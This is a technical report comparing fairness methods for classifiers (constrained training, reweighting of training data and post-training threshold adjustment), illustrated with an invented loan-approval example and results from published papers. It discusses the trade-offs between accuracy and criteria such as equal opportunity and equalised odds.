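The second task used data from Virginia and required the loss for each of five marital-status groups to be within 0.05 of the average. With a penalty weight of 0.3, the worst violation was 0.030. A weight of 0.4 reduced it to 0.001, with a loss of 0.512. SSL-ALM had a slightly higher loss, between 0.530 and 0.542, but its average violation rounded to zero at all four settings tried. On test data, the penalised network eventually violated the limit for divorced people.

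So on these tasks, constrained training was easier to tune but not clearly better than a well-chosen penalty. Ramirez and colleagues found a similar advantage in their test with a 70% target for one class. No penalty weight they tried had hit the target, but 15 of the 20 step sizes they tried for the multiplier did. The constrained classifier was 84% accurate, compared with 74% for the penalised classifier closest to the target. They concede that a finer search might well find a suitable weight. Their constrained runs took only 2% to 5% longer than penalised ones, so even a few extra runs to tune a penalty would take more time.

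The census benchmark also does not resolve the memorisation problem, because its unconstrained Oklahoma network was far from fitting every training example. The network's error rate was 18.6% on the training data and 20.9% on the test data.

### What people use instead of TFCO

The newer libraries mainly improve how training reaches the fairness constraints. That doesn't help a network that already meets them on the training data by memorising it, so a developer still needs early stopping, held-out data or a similar safeguard against overfitting.

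Gallego-Posada and colleagues designed Cooper, the PyTorch library modelled on TFCO, to work with any PyTorch optimiser. The user writes a function that returns the loss and each constraint's violation, and Cooper updates the network and the multipliers. Cooper includes TFCO's proxy-Lagrangian and adds augmented Lagrangians and controlled multiplier updates to reduce oscillation.

The loan example shows how an augmented Lagrangian can help. With ordinary multipliers, the lender's model alternated endlessly between gaps of 33.7 and 1.3 points. An augmented Lagrangian also adds a squared penalty to the training objective, here half the squared violation, whenever the model exceeds the limit. With the multiplier at zero, the objective is 0.22 + 0.287²/2 = 0.261 for the current rule and 0.25 for the model that also approves B's 0.4 row, so training picks the latter in the first round. That model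 meets the limit, so the multiplier stays at zero and the cycle never starts. If the coefficient on the squared term were less than about three-quarters as large, training would still pick the current rule in the first round.

Controlled updates use a PI controller, a device from engineering that responds to both the current error and the sum of past errors. An ordinary multiplier only adds up past violations, so it can stay high long after the model has met the limit. Responding to the current violation as well lets the multiplier fall sooner. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien show in *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (2025) that PI control is equivalent to the augmented Lagrangian method. On the cosine problem, which no fixed penalty solves, ordinary updates don't converge, but Ramirez and colleagues found that PI updates reached the right answer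 at every limit they tried, provided the damping was strong enough. The damping is one more setting to tune, and they consider the lack of a method that needs no such tuning the main obstacle to wider use.

Kliachkin's team offers its algorithms in a separate PyTorch package. *humancompatible.train* (2025), which introduces the package, warns that augmented Lagrangians have no convergence guarantee when both the loss and the constraints are non-convex and estimated from random batches.

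The same group in Prague has since developed another algorithm, described in *Stochastic Penalty-Barrier Method for Constrained Machine Learning* (Bosák, Kliachkin and colleagues, 2026). It scales each multiplier by a factor instead of adding to it. The factor is above 1 when the network violates the constraint and below 1 when it meets the constraint with room to spare. At the standard setting, the lender's violation of 0.287 would give a factor of 1.287. The algorithm averages the scaled multiplier with the old one to smooth out noise, and reacts more strongly to constraints that remain violated.

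In experiments on fairness and on networks that must obey physical laws, the new method matched or outperformed SSL-ALM. The time per pass through the data hardly depended on the number of constraints. With 90 to 9,900 constraints, each pass took at most 1.3 times as long as in training with a penalty. The 9,900 constraints are enough to compare every pair among 100 groups in both directions.

Bosák and colleagues prove that random batches make their version of the constraints stricter than the original, so any network that satisfies their version also satisfies the original constraints on average over the data distribution. They can't prove that training will find such a network. They also constructed a problem with two parameters and a single unit on which SSL-ALM, Switching Subgradient and their own method all fail, and can end up arbitrarily far from meeting the constraint.

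## What does reweighting the training data achieve?

With reweighting, training minimises the weighted sum of errors, so a mistake about an applicant with a weight of 2 counts twice as much as one about an applicant with a weight of 1. The lender can use any standard training method that accepts weights.

The usual formula comes from Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders, who published it in 2012 under the name "reweighing". An applicant from group g with outcome y gets the weight

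w(g, y) = P(g) × P(y) / P(g and y)

where each P is a share of the training data. The denominator is the share of applicants who belong to g and have outcome y. The numerator is what that share would be if group and outcome were independent. Combinations that are rarer than independence predicts therefore count for more.

Half of the 200 loan applicants belong to group A, and half of the 200 repay, so each of the four combinations of group and outcome would contain 50 people if the two were independent. In fact, 63 people in A repay and 37 default, while 37 in B repay and 63 default. Each person's weight is the expected count for their combination divided by the actual count, which is 50/63 = 0.79 for A's repayers and B's defaulters and 50/37 = 1.35 for A's defaulters and B's repayers. Each combination then has a total weight of 50, and the weighted repayment rate is 50% in both groups. This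 weighting makes group g and outcome y independent in any dataset, because multiplying P(g and y) by the weight gives P(g) × P(y).

The reweighting formula involves only groups and recorded outcomes, so it guarantees nothing about the predictions of a model trained on the weighted data.

### The lender's weighted model

Suppose the model sees each applicant's group and can decide separately for each row. In A's 0.6 row, the 12 repayers now have a total weight of 9.5 and the 8 defaulters 10.8, so the model refuses everyone in that row. In B's 0.4 row, the 12 repayers have a total weight of 16.2 and the 18 defaulters 14.3, so it approves everyone in that row. Its other decisions stay the same.

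| | Current rule (A, B) | Weighted model that sees the group (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 70%, 30% | 50%, 60% |
| TPR | 90.5%, 56.8% | 71.4%, 89.2% |
| FPR | 35.1%, 14.3% | 13.5%, 42.9% |
| Total errors | 44 of 200 (22%) | 54 of 200 (27%) |

Reweighting shrinks the approval gap from 40 points to 10 and the TPR gap from 33.7 to 17.8, but both gaps now favour B. Constrained training produced the same decisions when its multiplier rose too high.

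The weights have the same effect as a separate cut-off for each group, equal to that group's base rate. In A, the model approves a score s if s × 50/63 is greater than (1 − s) × 50/37, which means a score above 0.63. In B, the cut-off is 0.37.

These weights also have the same effect as a fixed penalty for violating demographic parity. If the lender minimised its error rate plus 0.13 times the amount by which A's approval rate exceeds B's, the four combinations would have effective weights of 0.74 and 1.26, in the same ratio as 0.79 and 1.35. The base rates determine the 0.13, so the lender has no setting to adjust if it wants a gap of 5 points or cares about true positive rates instead of approvals.

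Reweighting changes none of the decisions of a group-blind model that uses only the score. In the 0.4 row, the weighted share of repayers across both groups rises from 40% to 46%, which is still below half, and in the 0.6 row it stays at 60%, so the TPR gap remains 33.7 points. If other inputs partly reveal an applicant's group, the result could lie anywhere between these two cases.

### Which group gives way

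In *Reweighting is not Harmless*, Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) used simulated patients to find out who is worse off when reweighting narrows the gap. They varied the sizes of two groups and how common a medical condition was in each, and ran each setting 3,000 times.

In one setting, 13.5% of a minority group had the condition, compared with 10% of the majority. Reweighting narrowed a logistic regression's TPR gap between the groups from 10.3 percentage points to 2.1. About three-quarters of that improvement came from a fall in the minority's TPR from 69.3% to 63.2%, or roughly 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members of the group. When the majority had the higher rate of the condition instead, the fall in its TPR accounted for only 15% of the improvement.

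The difference follows from the formula. For a logistic regression that includes the group, the weights shift each group's predicted log-odds towards the overall rate. That rate is closer to the larger group's, so the smaller group's predictions shift more. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points in every setting and for all six types of model, so a developer who monitors only accuracy would miss the shift.

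Reweighting can also create a gap. A decision tree with a TPR gap of only 0.3 points between the two groups had a gap of 4.3 points in the opposite direction after reweighting. Ionescu and colleagues caution that all their models received group membership as an input, and that the effects may differ when only correlated inputs reveal it.

### Fair weights, unfair predictions

Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Projected Boosting with Fairness Constraints*, separate the fairness of the weights from the fairness of the predictions. They work with AdaBoost, which combines many very simple classifiers into one. In each round, AdaBoost puts more weight on the examples that the current combined classifier gets wrong, trains a one-question decision tree on the reweighted data, and adds that tree's vote to the total.

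The FairProj variant first moves the weights to the nearest set that meets a fairness limit, then trains the next tree with the adjusted weights. For equal opportunity, the limit applies to the difference between the two groups in the share of total weight that falls on their positive examples. The table gives test error and the TPR gap in points. The gap is between men and women for the first two datasets and between black and white defendants for COMPAS.

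| Method | Adult (census income) | German Credit | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaBoost | 14.6%, 18.5 | 25.5%, 9.7 | 33.1%, 18.8 |
| Kamiran and Calders weights | 14.7%, 11.5 | 25.1%, 5.7 | 33.8%, 17.9 |
| FairProj, limit of 0.25 | 18.9%, 4.3 | 26.7%, 4.6 | 33.1%, 18.8 |
| FairProj, limit of 0.10 | 19.6%, 2.9 | 26.5%, 6.3 | 34.0%, 16.9 |

The results on COMPAS show most clearly that fair weights are not enough to make a classifier fair. AdaBoost's own weights already met the limit of 0.25, so FairProj changed nothing and the TPR gap stayed at 18.8 points. The lender's data would also meet this limit, since A's repayers make up 31.5% of all applicants and B's make up 18.5%, a difference of 0.13.

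The Kamiran and Calders weights performed fairly well in this comparison. On Adult they removed more than a third of the gap with almost no loss of accuracy, though on COMPAS they barely helped. FairProj's larger reductions on Adult are harder to interpret, because it stopped after about ten rounds or fewer while AdaBoost ran for 100. We can't tell how much of the improvement came from the weights without a run of ordinary AdaBoost that stops equally early.

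Asiaee and Aryan also prove that training error falls at a guaranteed rate as long as each tree's advantage over guessing is larger than a "fairness cost", which measures how far the weights had to move. In the Adult run they examined, the average advantage was 0.133 and the average fairness cost was 0.326, so the guarantee did not apply. Even so, the advantage was only 0.002 lower, at 0.131, when measured on the original weights.

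One way to tie weights to predictions is to try many sets of weights and keep those that work. *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (Saini, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) does this with a genetic algorithm. The algorithm starts with random sets, each containing a weight between 0 and 2 for every combination of group and outcome. It trains a model with each set and recombines the sets that give the best mix of accuracy and fairness. In tests on eleven datasets, the search could find better trade-offs than the fixed formula. It helped most when the goal was demographic parity and less when the goal was to equalise missed cases across groups. The search requires a lot of training because it tests every candidate set by ten-fold cross-validation.

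### Weights that follow the violations

A Lagrange multiplier is a more direct way to choose the weights. Refusing a repayer in B adds 1/200 to the lender's error rate and 1/37 to the TPR gap, so with a multiplier of λ it adds 1/200 + λ/37 to the objective. An ordinary mistake adds 1/200, so repayers in B get a weight of 1 + 200λ/37. Refusing a repayer in A narrows the gap, so repayers in A get a weight of 1 − 200λ/63. Defaulters keep a weight of 1.

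At λ = 0.1, B's repayers have a weight of 1.54 and A's repayers 0.68. The model then approves B's 0.4 row but keeps approving A's 0.6 row, giving the same 1.3-point gap and 25% error as constrained training. The Kamiran and Calders weights led to a larger gap and two more points of error because they target a different criterion and nobody chose the size of the adjustment.

The reductions method, which Alekh Agarwal and colleagues introduced in 2018, uses this equivalence to turn constrained training into a series of ordinary weighted problems. Each round trains a complete model on the current weights, measures how far it violates each constraint, and adjusts the multipliers and hence the weights. The method produces a stochastic classifier. Unlike TFCO, which needs smooth proxies for its gradient steps, it treats the training procedure as a black box. It can therefore use decision trees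 or any other model that accepts weights, but it must retrain the model many times.

It can also reach a useless solution. In Asiaee and Aryan's tests, it had a TPR gap of exactly zero on Adult and German Credit, and its errors of 23.9% and 30.0% were identical across ten random splits. Those error rates are close to the smaller class's share of each dataset, so the method probably gave everyone the same prediction.

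*FairGrad* (Maheshwari and Perrot, 2022) avoids the retraining by updating the weights at every gradient step. It measures the current model's fairness on each batch, adjusts the multipliers accordingly, and recalculates the group weights from them. A PyTorch user only has to replace the loss function. Maheshwari and Perrot used it to fine-tune an image network that predicts gender from face photos, aiming for demographic parity between racial groups. The groups' average deviation from the overall rate fell from 4.5 points to 1.1, and accuracy fell from 86.9% to 84.0%. They have no proof that the procedure converges, or that a fair solution exists in every case.

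FairGrad allows negative weights, which reward the model for making mistakes. The lender might need them if it wants equal accuracy in both groups. Its current rule is 81% accurate in A and 75% in B, and no rule can do better in B. Equal accuracy therefore requires worse decisions in A, but as long as A has a positive weight, training will keep favouring the most accurate decisions there. Maheshwari and Perrot prove a general version of this result and connect it to "levelling down", where a model becomes fairer only by harming the group that was better off. Where FairGrad would give an example a negative weight, the reductions method reverses the example's label and keeps the weight positive.

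Negative weights may help in harder tasks. *Re-weighting Based Group Fairness Regularization via Classwise Robust Optimization* (Jung, Park and colleagues, 2023) compared methods for making age prediction from photos similarly accurate across ethnic groups. The Kamiran and Calders weights and two adaptive schemes restricted to positive weights were ineffective, but the paper's own method, FairDRO, which allows negative weights, greatly improved the trade-off between accuracy and fairness.

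For each class separately, when there are two groups, FairDRO gives the group with the higher loss a weight of ½ + √ρ/2 and the other group ½ − √ρ/2. The user sets ρ, and the second weight is negative if ρ is above 1. The weights would swap abruptly whenever the other group's loss became higher. Jung and colleagues saw such oscillation and reduced it by making the updates smaller as training went on.

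### Weights as a correction for biased labels

So far, this report has treated the recorded outcomes as the truth. Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, instead assume that the true labels satisfy the fairness criterion and that the recorded labels violate it because whoever assigned them was biased.

To make this precise, they assume that the person tried to be accurate. Among all the ways of labelling that contain a given amount of bias, the recorded one is the closest to the truth, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It follows that

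true probability of y ∝ recorded probability of y × exp(λ × c(x, y))

where c(x, y) is the amount that giving label y to person x contributes to the fairness constraint, and λ reflects the strength of the bias. Since the correction is a multiplication, it can take the form of a weight on each example. Training on the recorded labels with these weights is equivalent to training on the true labels, although with a somewhat different mix of people.

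λ is unknown, so the algorithm finds it by trial. It trains a model with equal weights, measures the violation, adjusts λ, recalculates the weights and trains again. In practice this is close to the reductions method, but the weights are always positive and the labels never change. Jiang and Nachum consider the unchanged labels a legal advantage, because training on altered labels could count as using falsified data.

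They tested the idea on images of handwritten digits, for which they knew the true labels. They changed a random 20% of the training labels to "2" and set the algorithm a target of 10% twos. A model trained on the corrupted labels was 88.2% accurate on correctly labelled test images. Reweighting raised accuracy to 96.2%, close to the 97.9% of a model trained on the true labels, while a Lagrangian method reached 94.1%. The test suits the method well, since the algorithm was given the correct target rate. Their comparison on five standard fairness datasets cannot confirm the theory, because it measures errors against the recorded labels rather than the true ones.

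On this reading, the weighted lender's 27% isn't a true error rate, because it is measured against an incorrect record. But the lender would need a reason to believe that a fair record would show A and B repaying equally often. Whether someone repaid is a fairly objective fact, so this assumption is difficult to defend here. It is more plausible for medical diagnoses. Ionescu and colleagues point out that women from minority groups are less likely to be screened for postpartum depression, so the data may understate how common it is among them, and raising their predicted risk may correct for this. But if the condition really is more common in a group and doctors record it accurately, the same formula lowers the group's predicted risk and more cases go undetected. The training data alone isn't enough to determine which situation applies.

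### Why weights fade in deep networks

Like constraints, weights have little effect once a network fits all its training data. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell 5,000 photos of cats from 5,000 photos of dogs, with weights that favoured one class by up to 256 to 1. Early in training, the share of test images that a network labelled as dogs depended strongly on the weights. After 1,000 passes through the data, no clear relationship remained. Networks trained with different weights also agreed on individual images about as often as networks that differed only in their random starting point.

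The explanation comes from earlier work on linear models. If a boundary can separate the two classes perfectly, continued training with the usual loss moves it towards the position with the widest margin on both sides. That position depends on where the nearest examples lie, not on their weights. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) gave a formal account for deep networks in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. Vo (2025) repeated the cat-and-dog experiment on a smaller scale in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* and got the same result.

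Adaptive weights have the same problem. In *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) consider any method that changes the weights during training, provided the weights converge to positive values. In a linear model with more parameters than examples, every gradient step is a combination of the training inputs. The weights change the proportions, but only one set of parameters reachable by such steps fits all the examples exactly, so every weighting leads to the same model. They extend the result to very wide networks trained with a squared loss. The result doesn't cover methods with negative weights, or networks whose training stops before they fit the data.

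The second exception matters in practice because developers usually stop fine-tuning after three or four passes through the data. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, a language model, the effect of strong weights took over 100 passes to settle. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2026) examines the earlier stage of training in a small network learning four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10 each. Without weights, the network could tell the common digits apart by step 40 but took until step 183 to separate the rare ones. With weights, it learned all the distinctions by about step 70. The paper's theory predicts that both versions eventually reach the same solution. The imbalance was between classes, not demographic groups, but a lender training a large network on reweighted data would have the same reason to stop early.

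Byrd and Lipton found that weight decay, the penalty on large parameters, also preserves some of the effect of the weighting, but dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, does not. They object that the strength of the weighting then depends on an apparently unrelated setting, with no principled way to choose it. Zhai and colleagues add that the penalty must be strong enough to noticeably worsen the fit to the training data. *STaR-DRO* (2026) reports an encouraging example with adaptive group weights on a three-billion-parameter language model. Stronger weight decay lowered the validation loss in all nine groups, and the range of group losses narrowed from 0.22–0.34 to 0.21–0.29.

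Other remedies change the loss or the data. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) replaces the usual loss with one that falls off more slowly for examples the network already classifies correctly, and finds that weights then keep their effect even when the network fits every training example. Byrd and Lipton found that removing examples also works where weighting fails. To make group and outcome independent this way, the lender would have to cut each combination of the two to 37 people, discarding 52 of its 200 applicants. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies a less wasteful option, retraining only the network's last layer on weighted data. With so few parameters to adjust, the layer usually can't fit every example, so the weights still influence which mistakes it makes.

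## What does adjusting thresholds after training achieve?

The lender can keep its model and lower group B's threshold from 0.5 to 0.35, which gives loans to the 30 people in B's 0.4 row. The decisions are then the same as those of the best single model from constrained training, with a TPR gap of 1.3 points and 50 errors, but the lender doesn't have to retrain anything.

With more than four score levels, there would be many pairs of thresholds to choose from. Hardt and colleagues developed a mostly geometric method for finding the best pair.

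### One curve for each group

Lowering a threshold raises both the TPR and the FPR. A plot of the TPR against the FPR at every threshold is called an ROC curve, and Hardt and colleagues draw one for each group. The lender's two curves pass through these points:

| Lowest score approved | Group A: FPR, TPR | Group B: FPR, TPR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 13.5%, 71.4% | 1.6%, 24.3% |
| 0.6 | 35.1%, 90.5% | 14.3%, 56.8% |
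| 0.4 | 51.4%, 96.8% | 42.9%, 89.2% |
| 0.1 | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |

The lender can reach any point on the straight line between two thresholds' points on a group's curve by choosing between those thresholds at random. It can also reach points below the curve by ignoring some applicants' scores and tossing a coin instead. For each group, the lender can therefore reach the whole region between the curve and the diagonal, the line on which repayers and defaulters are equally likely to get a loan. The overlap of the two regions contains every pair of rates that the groups can share.

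Equalised odds requires both groups to be at the same point in this overlap, and the lender picks the point with the lowest cost. Equal opportunity only requires them to have the same TPR, so each group can stay on its own curve. Hardt and colleagues show that the total cost is then a bowl-shaped function of the shared TPR, which makes the minimum easy to find.

For the lender, the minimum is at a TPR of 89.2%. The lender reaches this in B by approving everyone who scores 0.4 or higher. To lower A's TPR from 90.5% to the same level, the lender refuses about 7% of the applicants in A's 0.6 row at random. The table compares this rule with others, using expected errors for rules that involve random decisions.

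| Rule | TPR (A, B) | FPR (A, B) | Errors per 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold of 0.5 | 90.5%, 56.8% | 35.1%, 14.3% | 44 |
| Lower threshold for B, no lottery | 90.5%, 89.2% | 35.1%, 42.9% | 50 |
| Exact equal opportunity | 89.2%, 89.2% | 33.7%, 42.9% | 50.3 |
| Exact demographic parity, approving 60% | 81.0%, 89.2% | 24.3%, 42.9% | 52 |
| Exact equalised odds | 89.2%, 89.2% | 42.9%, 42.9% | 53.7 |

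Equalised odds costs the most because the lender must deliberately make worse decisions about A's applicants. One way is to ignore the scores of a random 8.5% of them and approve 43% of that group. Among the rest, the lender approves everyone in the top two rows and 48% of the 0.4 row. *Attainability and Optimality* (2022) notes that performance after this kind of correction is no better than in the weakest group, and often worse.

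A rule that makes only slightly more errors than the minimum may treat people very differently. The lender could also equalise the TPRs at 71.4% by refusing A's whole 0.6 row and approving 45% of B's 0.4 row. This rule makes 50.7 errors, less than half an error more than the minimum, but it approves about 94 people instead of 129. A lender should look at such alternatives before accepting the rule with the fewest errors.

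In the American credit data that Hardt and colleagues studied, a wrongly approved loan cost about 4.6 times as much as a wrongly refused one. A single race-blind threshold kept 99.3% of the maximum profit. Group thresholds kept 92.8% for equal opportunity, 80.2% for equalised odds and 69.8% for demographic parity. The order of equalised odds and demographic parity was reversed in the invented lender's data, so the ranking depends on the population and on the cost of each kind of error.

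Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, made a similar calculation for 3,377 defendants in Broward County, Florida. They compared rules that detained 30% of the defendants. They estimated that released defendants would commit 9% more violent crime under thresholds that equalised detention rates between black and white defendants than under a single threshold. The estimated increase was 7% under thresholds that equalised FPRs.

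All these rules need scores. If a vendor gives the lender only the yes-or-no decisions made at a threshold of 0.5, the lender can't distinguish B's 0.4 row from its 0.1 row. The way to equalise the TPRs with the fewest errors is then to refuse 37% of A's 70 approved applicants at random, which lowers A's TPR to 56.8% and produces 60.4 errors instead of 50.3.

### The standard tool

Fairlearn, an open-source Python library, implements the method as ThresholdOptimizer. The user supplies a model, a fairness criterion and a measure of performance. The tool tries the possible thresholds in each group and picks the combination that performs best while meeting the criterion. Where no single threshold for a group would meet the criterion exactly, it randomly chooses between two.

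Fairlearn's guide demonstrates this on hospital records of people with diabetes, where the goal is to predict readmission with equal TPRs for women and men. The fitted rule predicts readmission for every woman who scores above 0.110 and, at random, for 37% of those who score between 0.096 and 0.110. The threshold for men is effectively 0.104, because men who score just below it have only a 0.2% chance of a positive prediction.

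The guide's equalised-odds example, which compares racial groups, relies much more on chance. The tool ignores the score for 44.5% of Asian patients and 31.1% of Hispanic patients, and instead predicts readmission at random with a probability of 51.1%. The ROC curve for Asian patients lies above all the others, so the tool has to lower it the most. I find it hard to imagine a hospital accepting this.

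ThresholdOptimizer is designed for exact equality, which a lender with a 5-point limit doesn't need. The guide's examples fit the thresholds to the model's training data, so if a network has memorised those data, the thresholds have nothing to correct. A developer can instead give the tool a finished model and fit the thresholds on people the model has not seen.

### When constrained training cannot do better

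Suppose the score is the true probability of repayment, given everything the lender knows about an applicant, including their group. Then any classifier that meets a fairness limit, however complicated, can be replaced by a rule that uses only the score and the group and is just as accurate and fair. The rule gives each applicant the decision the classifier would make about a random person from the same group with the same score. Because those two people are equally likely to repay, every group's TPR, FPR and error rate stays the same on average.

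Hardt and colleagues use this argument to prove that the best classifier under equal opportunity or equalised odds needs no other information. Developers can therefore train the model without regard to fairness, as long as its scores are right.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that the best rule under demographic parity, or under equal FPRs, is a fixed threshold for each group. If a rule approved some people while refusing others in the same group with higher scores, the decision maker could improve it by swapping them. The result also holds when the FPRs are allowed to differ slightly. The theorem assumes that no block of people shares exactly the same score. The lender's applicants do share scores, so its best rules sometimes approve only some of the applicants in a row, chosen by lottery.

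*The cost of fairness in classification* (Menon and Williamson, 2017) derives the same form of rule for a classifier that minimises error plus a penalty for unfairness. If the classifier takes the group as an input, the penalty just moves each group's threshold by a constant.

This explains why constrained training and post-processing keep arriving at the same loan decisions. As the previous section showed, a Lagrange multiplier of λ on the TPR gap changes the weights on repayers. These weights are equivalent to the thresholds

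A: 1/(2 − 200λ/63)  B: 1/(2 + 200λ/37)

Training kept alternating between two models at the multiplier λ = 0.0925, where B's threshold is exactly 0.4. Choosing at random between two thresholds for B gives the same result as the best mixture of those models, with 49.3 expected errors. At λ = 0.105, A's threshold reaches 0.6, and the lender has to split the 0.6 row to get exact equality.

*Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (2024) proves more generally that training with the right penalties for each group's mistakes produces the same classifier as adjusting the thresholds afterwards. A lender with accurate scores and known groups can therefore get the same result faster by adjusting thresholds than by retraining.

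### A case where post-processing fails badly

*Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) constructs a population in which correcting a model after training works very badly. The table shows one version, using loans to 1,000 people from two groups, C and D. The only inputs are the applicant's group and whether they have savings.

| Applicants | Would repay | Would default | Chance of repayment |
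|---|---|---|---|
| C, savings | 360 | 10 | 97.3% |
| C, no savings | 90 | 40 | 69.2% |
| D, savings | 40 | 90 | 30.8% |
| D, no savings | 10 | 360 | 2.7% |

The most accurate rule approves everyone in C and nobody in D, with an error rate of 10%. It violates equalised odds as badly as a rule can, because C's TPR and FPR are both 100% and D's are both zero. Approving everyone with savings would satisfy equalised odds exactly, with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 20% in both groups, but would raise the error rate to 20%.

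Now suppose the lender trains a model that outputs only yes or no, and corrects its decisions afterwards. The model approves C and refuses D, so its output contains no information beyond the group. To equalise the odds, the correction has to treat C and D alike, so it has no information left to use and its error rate is 50%. Constrained training could have found the savings rule.

The lender's mistake was to discard the probabilities. Using the four figures in the last column, it could approve people above 0.8 in C and above 0.2 in D, which would select exactly the people with savings. Woodworth and colleagues show that training with the hinge loss, TFCO's default stand-in for the error rate, causes the same failure. A developer who plans to adjust thresholds afterwards should therefore train with a loss that rewards accurate probabilities, such as the one used in logistic regression.

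But probabilities don't help if the model is too simple to get them right. In another example from Woodworth and colleagues, a linear model may use only one input. It uses the group, because that predicts repayment better than savings do, and gives everyone in C a score of 0.9 and everyone in D 0.1. The correction can again use only the group and ends up at 50%. If the fairness limit had applied during training, the model would have used savings instead.

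### What the score has to preserve

The optimality theorem assumes that the score is the true probability given all the inputs, and the counterexample violates that assumption. Calibration within each group isn't enough to satisfy it. The one-input model is perfectly calibrated in both C and D, since 90% of C and 10% of D repay, but it gives people in C without savings a score of 0.9 when only 69.2% of them repay.

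*A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (Xian and Zhao, 2024) cites a weaker condition that Globus-Harris and colleagues established in 2023. Post-processing matches constrained training if the score is multicalibrated, which roughly means that it stays calibrated within every subset of people that the permitted models can pick out. The one-input model's score does not meet this condition because another permitted model could pick out people with savings.

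A score that is nearly right gives a nearly optimal result. Hardt and colleagues compare the learned score's TPR and FPR in each group with those of the ideal score at the same threshold. If these rates never differ by more than d, the corrected classifier's error is at most 2√2 × d above the lowest possible under the same fairness criterion. A difference of 1 percentage point can therefore raise the error by at most 2.8 points. Xian and Zhao find that errors in the score matter more when the permitted gap is small, so a rapid fall in accuracy near exact equality may come from these errors rather than from an unavoidable conflict between fairness and accuracy.

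The counterexample relies on groups with repayment rates of 90% and 10%, and on a model that ignores its second-best input. How often real models resemble it is an empirical question, but experiments on real data, covered in the next section, mostly favour post-processing. I would worry more about a vendor's crude risk categories, or a model with very few inputs, than about an ordinary model with many.

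The invented lender can't tell from its table whether retraining would do better than adjusting thresholds. Its scores are calibrated in A and B, but an input the model doesn't use might separate good risks from bad among applicants who score 0.6. If so, a model trained with that input could beat any pair of thresholds on the current score.

### Thresholds fitted to few people

Exact equality in a sample is rarely very useful. The lottery in A's 0.6 row removes a TPR gap of 1.3 points by refusing about 1.4 people on average. The standard error of that gap is 6.3 points, so the lender can't tell whether the lottery brings the true TPRs closer together or pushes them further apart.

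Woodworth and colleagues derive a bound on this noise. If every combination of group and outcome has at least about 9,200 people, the larger of a fixed classifier's measured gaps in TPR and FPR is within 5 percentage points of the true value with 95% confidence. The lender's rarest combinations, B's repayers and A's defaulters, each make up 18.5% of applicants, so it would need about 50,000 applicants. The bound allows for the worst case, so fewer would probably be enough in practice.

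Post-processing still has a statistical advantage, because it fits only a few numbers for each group. Its guarantee on new data doesn't weaken as the underlying model gets more complex, whereas the unfairness left after constrained training can grow with the model's complexity.

Woodworth and colleagues therefore recommend training with a fairness limit on half the data, then correcting the result on the other half. If the first step leaves a gap of α in TPR or FPR, removing it adds at most α to the error rate. For example, the lender's constrained model has an FPR gap of 7.7 points, and enforcing exact equalised odds adds 1.8 points of error. This procedure would also have avoided the failure in the savings example, because the first step would have found the right input. However, the first step can take exponential time, even for linear models, so a developer has to use an approximate method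 such as TFCO's.

### Calibrated scores and equal error rates

Setting a separate threshold for each group doesn't change the scores, so they stay calibrated. But it does change how likely approved applicants are to repay. After the lender lowers B's threshold, 81% of approved applicants in A repay, but only 55% in B.

Sometimes people use the score directly, as when a judge reads a risk estimate. *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) extends false positive and false negative rates to scores. The false positive rate becomes the average score among actual negatives, and the false negative rate becomes the average of 1 minus the score among actual positives. Kleinberg and colleagues had shown that calibrated scores cannot equalise both rates across groups when base rates differ, but they can sometimes equalise one of the rates, or one weighted sum of the two.

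The best way to equalise one error measure is unappealing because it disregards some people's records. The decision maker picks people at random from the group with the lower error and replaces their scores with that group's base rate. In the loan example, defaulters have an average score of 0.365 in A and 0.262 in B. To equalise these averages, the lender would have to give 95% of B's applicants the group's base rate of 0.37 as their score.

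The lender can't equalise the average scores of repayers, which are 0.786 in A and 0.554 in B. Even if it withheld every score in A, repayers there would average 0.63, which is above B's average.

Pleiss and colleagues found both problems in real data. On the census income data, they could equalise the false negative rates of women and men while keeping the scores calibrated, but the gap in false positive rates widened. On COMPAS, it was impossible to equalise the false positive rates of black and white defendants while keeping the scores calibrated. Post-processing and constrained training both achieved equalised odds on COMPAS but lost calibration, so switching methods does not avoid the conflict between the two goals.

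### Unknown groups and more than two classes

Group thresholds require the lender to know each applicant's group at the moment of decision, and the law may restrict its use, as a later section discusses. If the lender doesn't know the group, it can estimate it. Menon and Williamson show that the best group-blind rule for demographic parity approves an applicant if

p − c − λ(q − c̄) > 0

where p is the chance of repayment, q is the chance of belonging to the favoured group, c is the ordinary threshold and c̄ is a constant. The more an applicant resembles the favoured group, the higher the threshold. The developer trains one model for p and another for q, and can then vary λ without retraining either. For equal opportunity, q is the chance of belonging to the favoured group among people who repay, and the correction multiplies p instead of shifting the threshold.

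This can be awkward when the inputs reveal little about the group, as the loan example shows. If the lender sees only the score, lowering everyone's threshold to 0.35 reduces the TPR gap to 7.6 points, with 52 errors. To get within 5 points with the fewest errors, the lender must refuse about 6% of the people who score 0.9, because 83% of the repayers among them belong to A. This brings the total to 54.7 errors, compared with 49.3 when the lender knows the groups, and the extra refusals fall on the best applicants of both groups.

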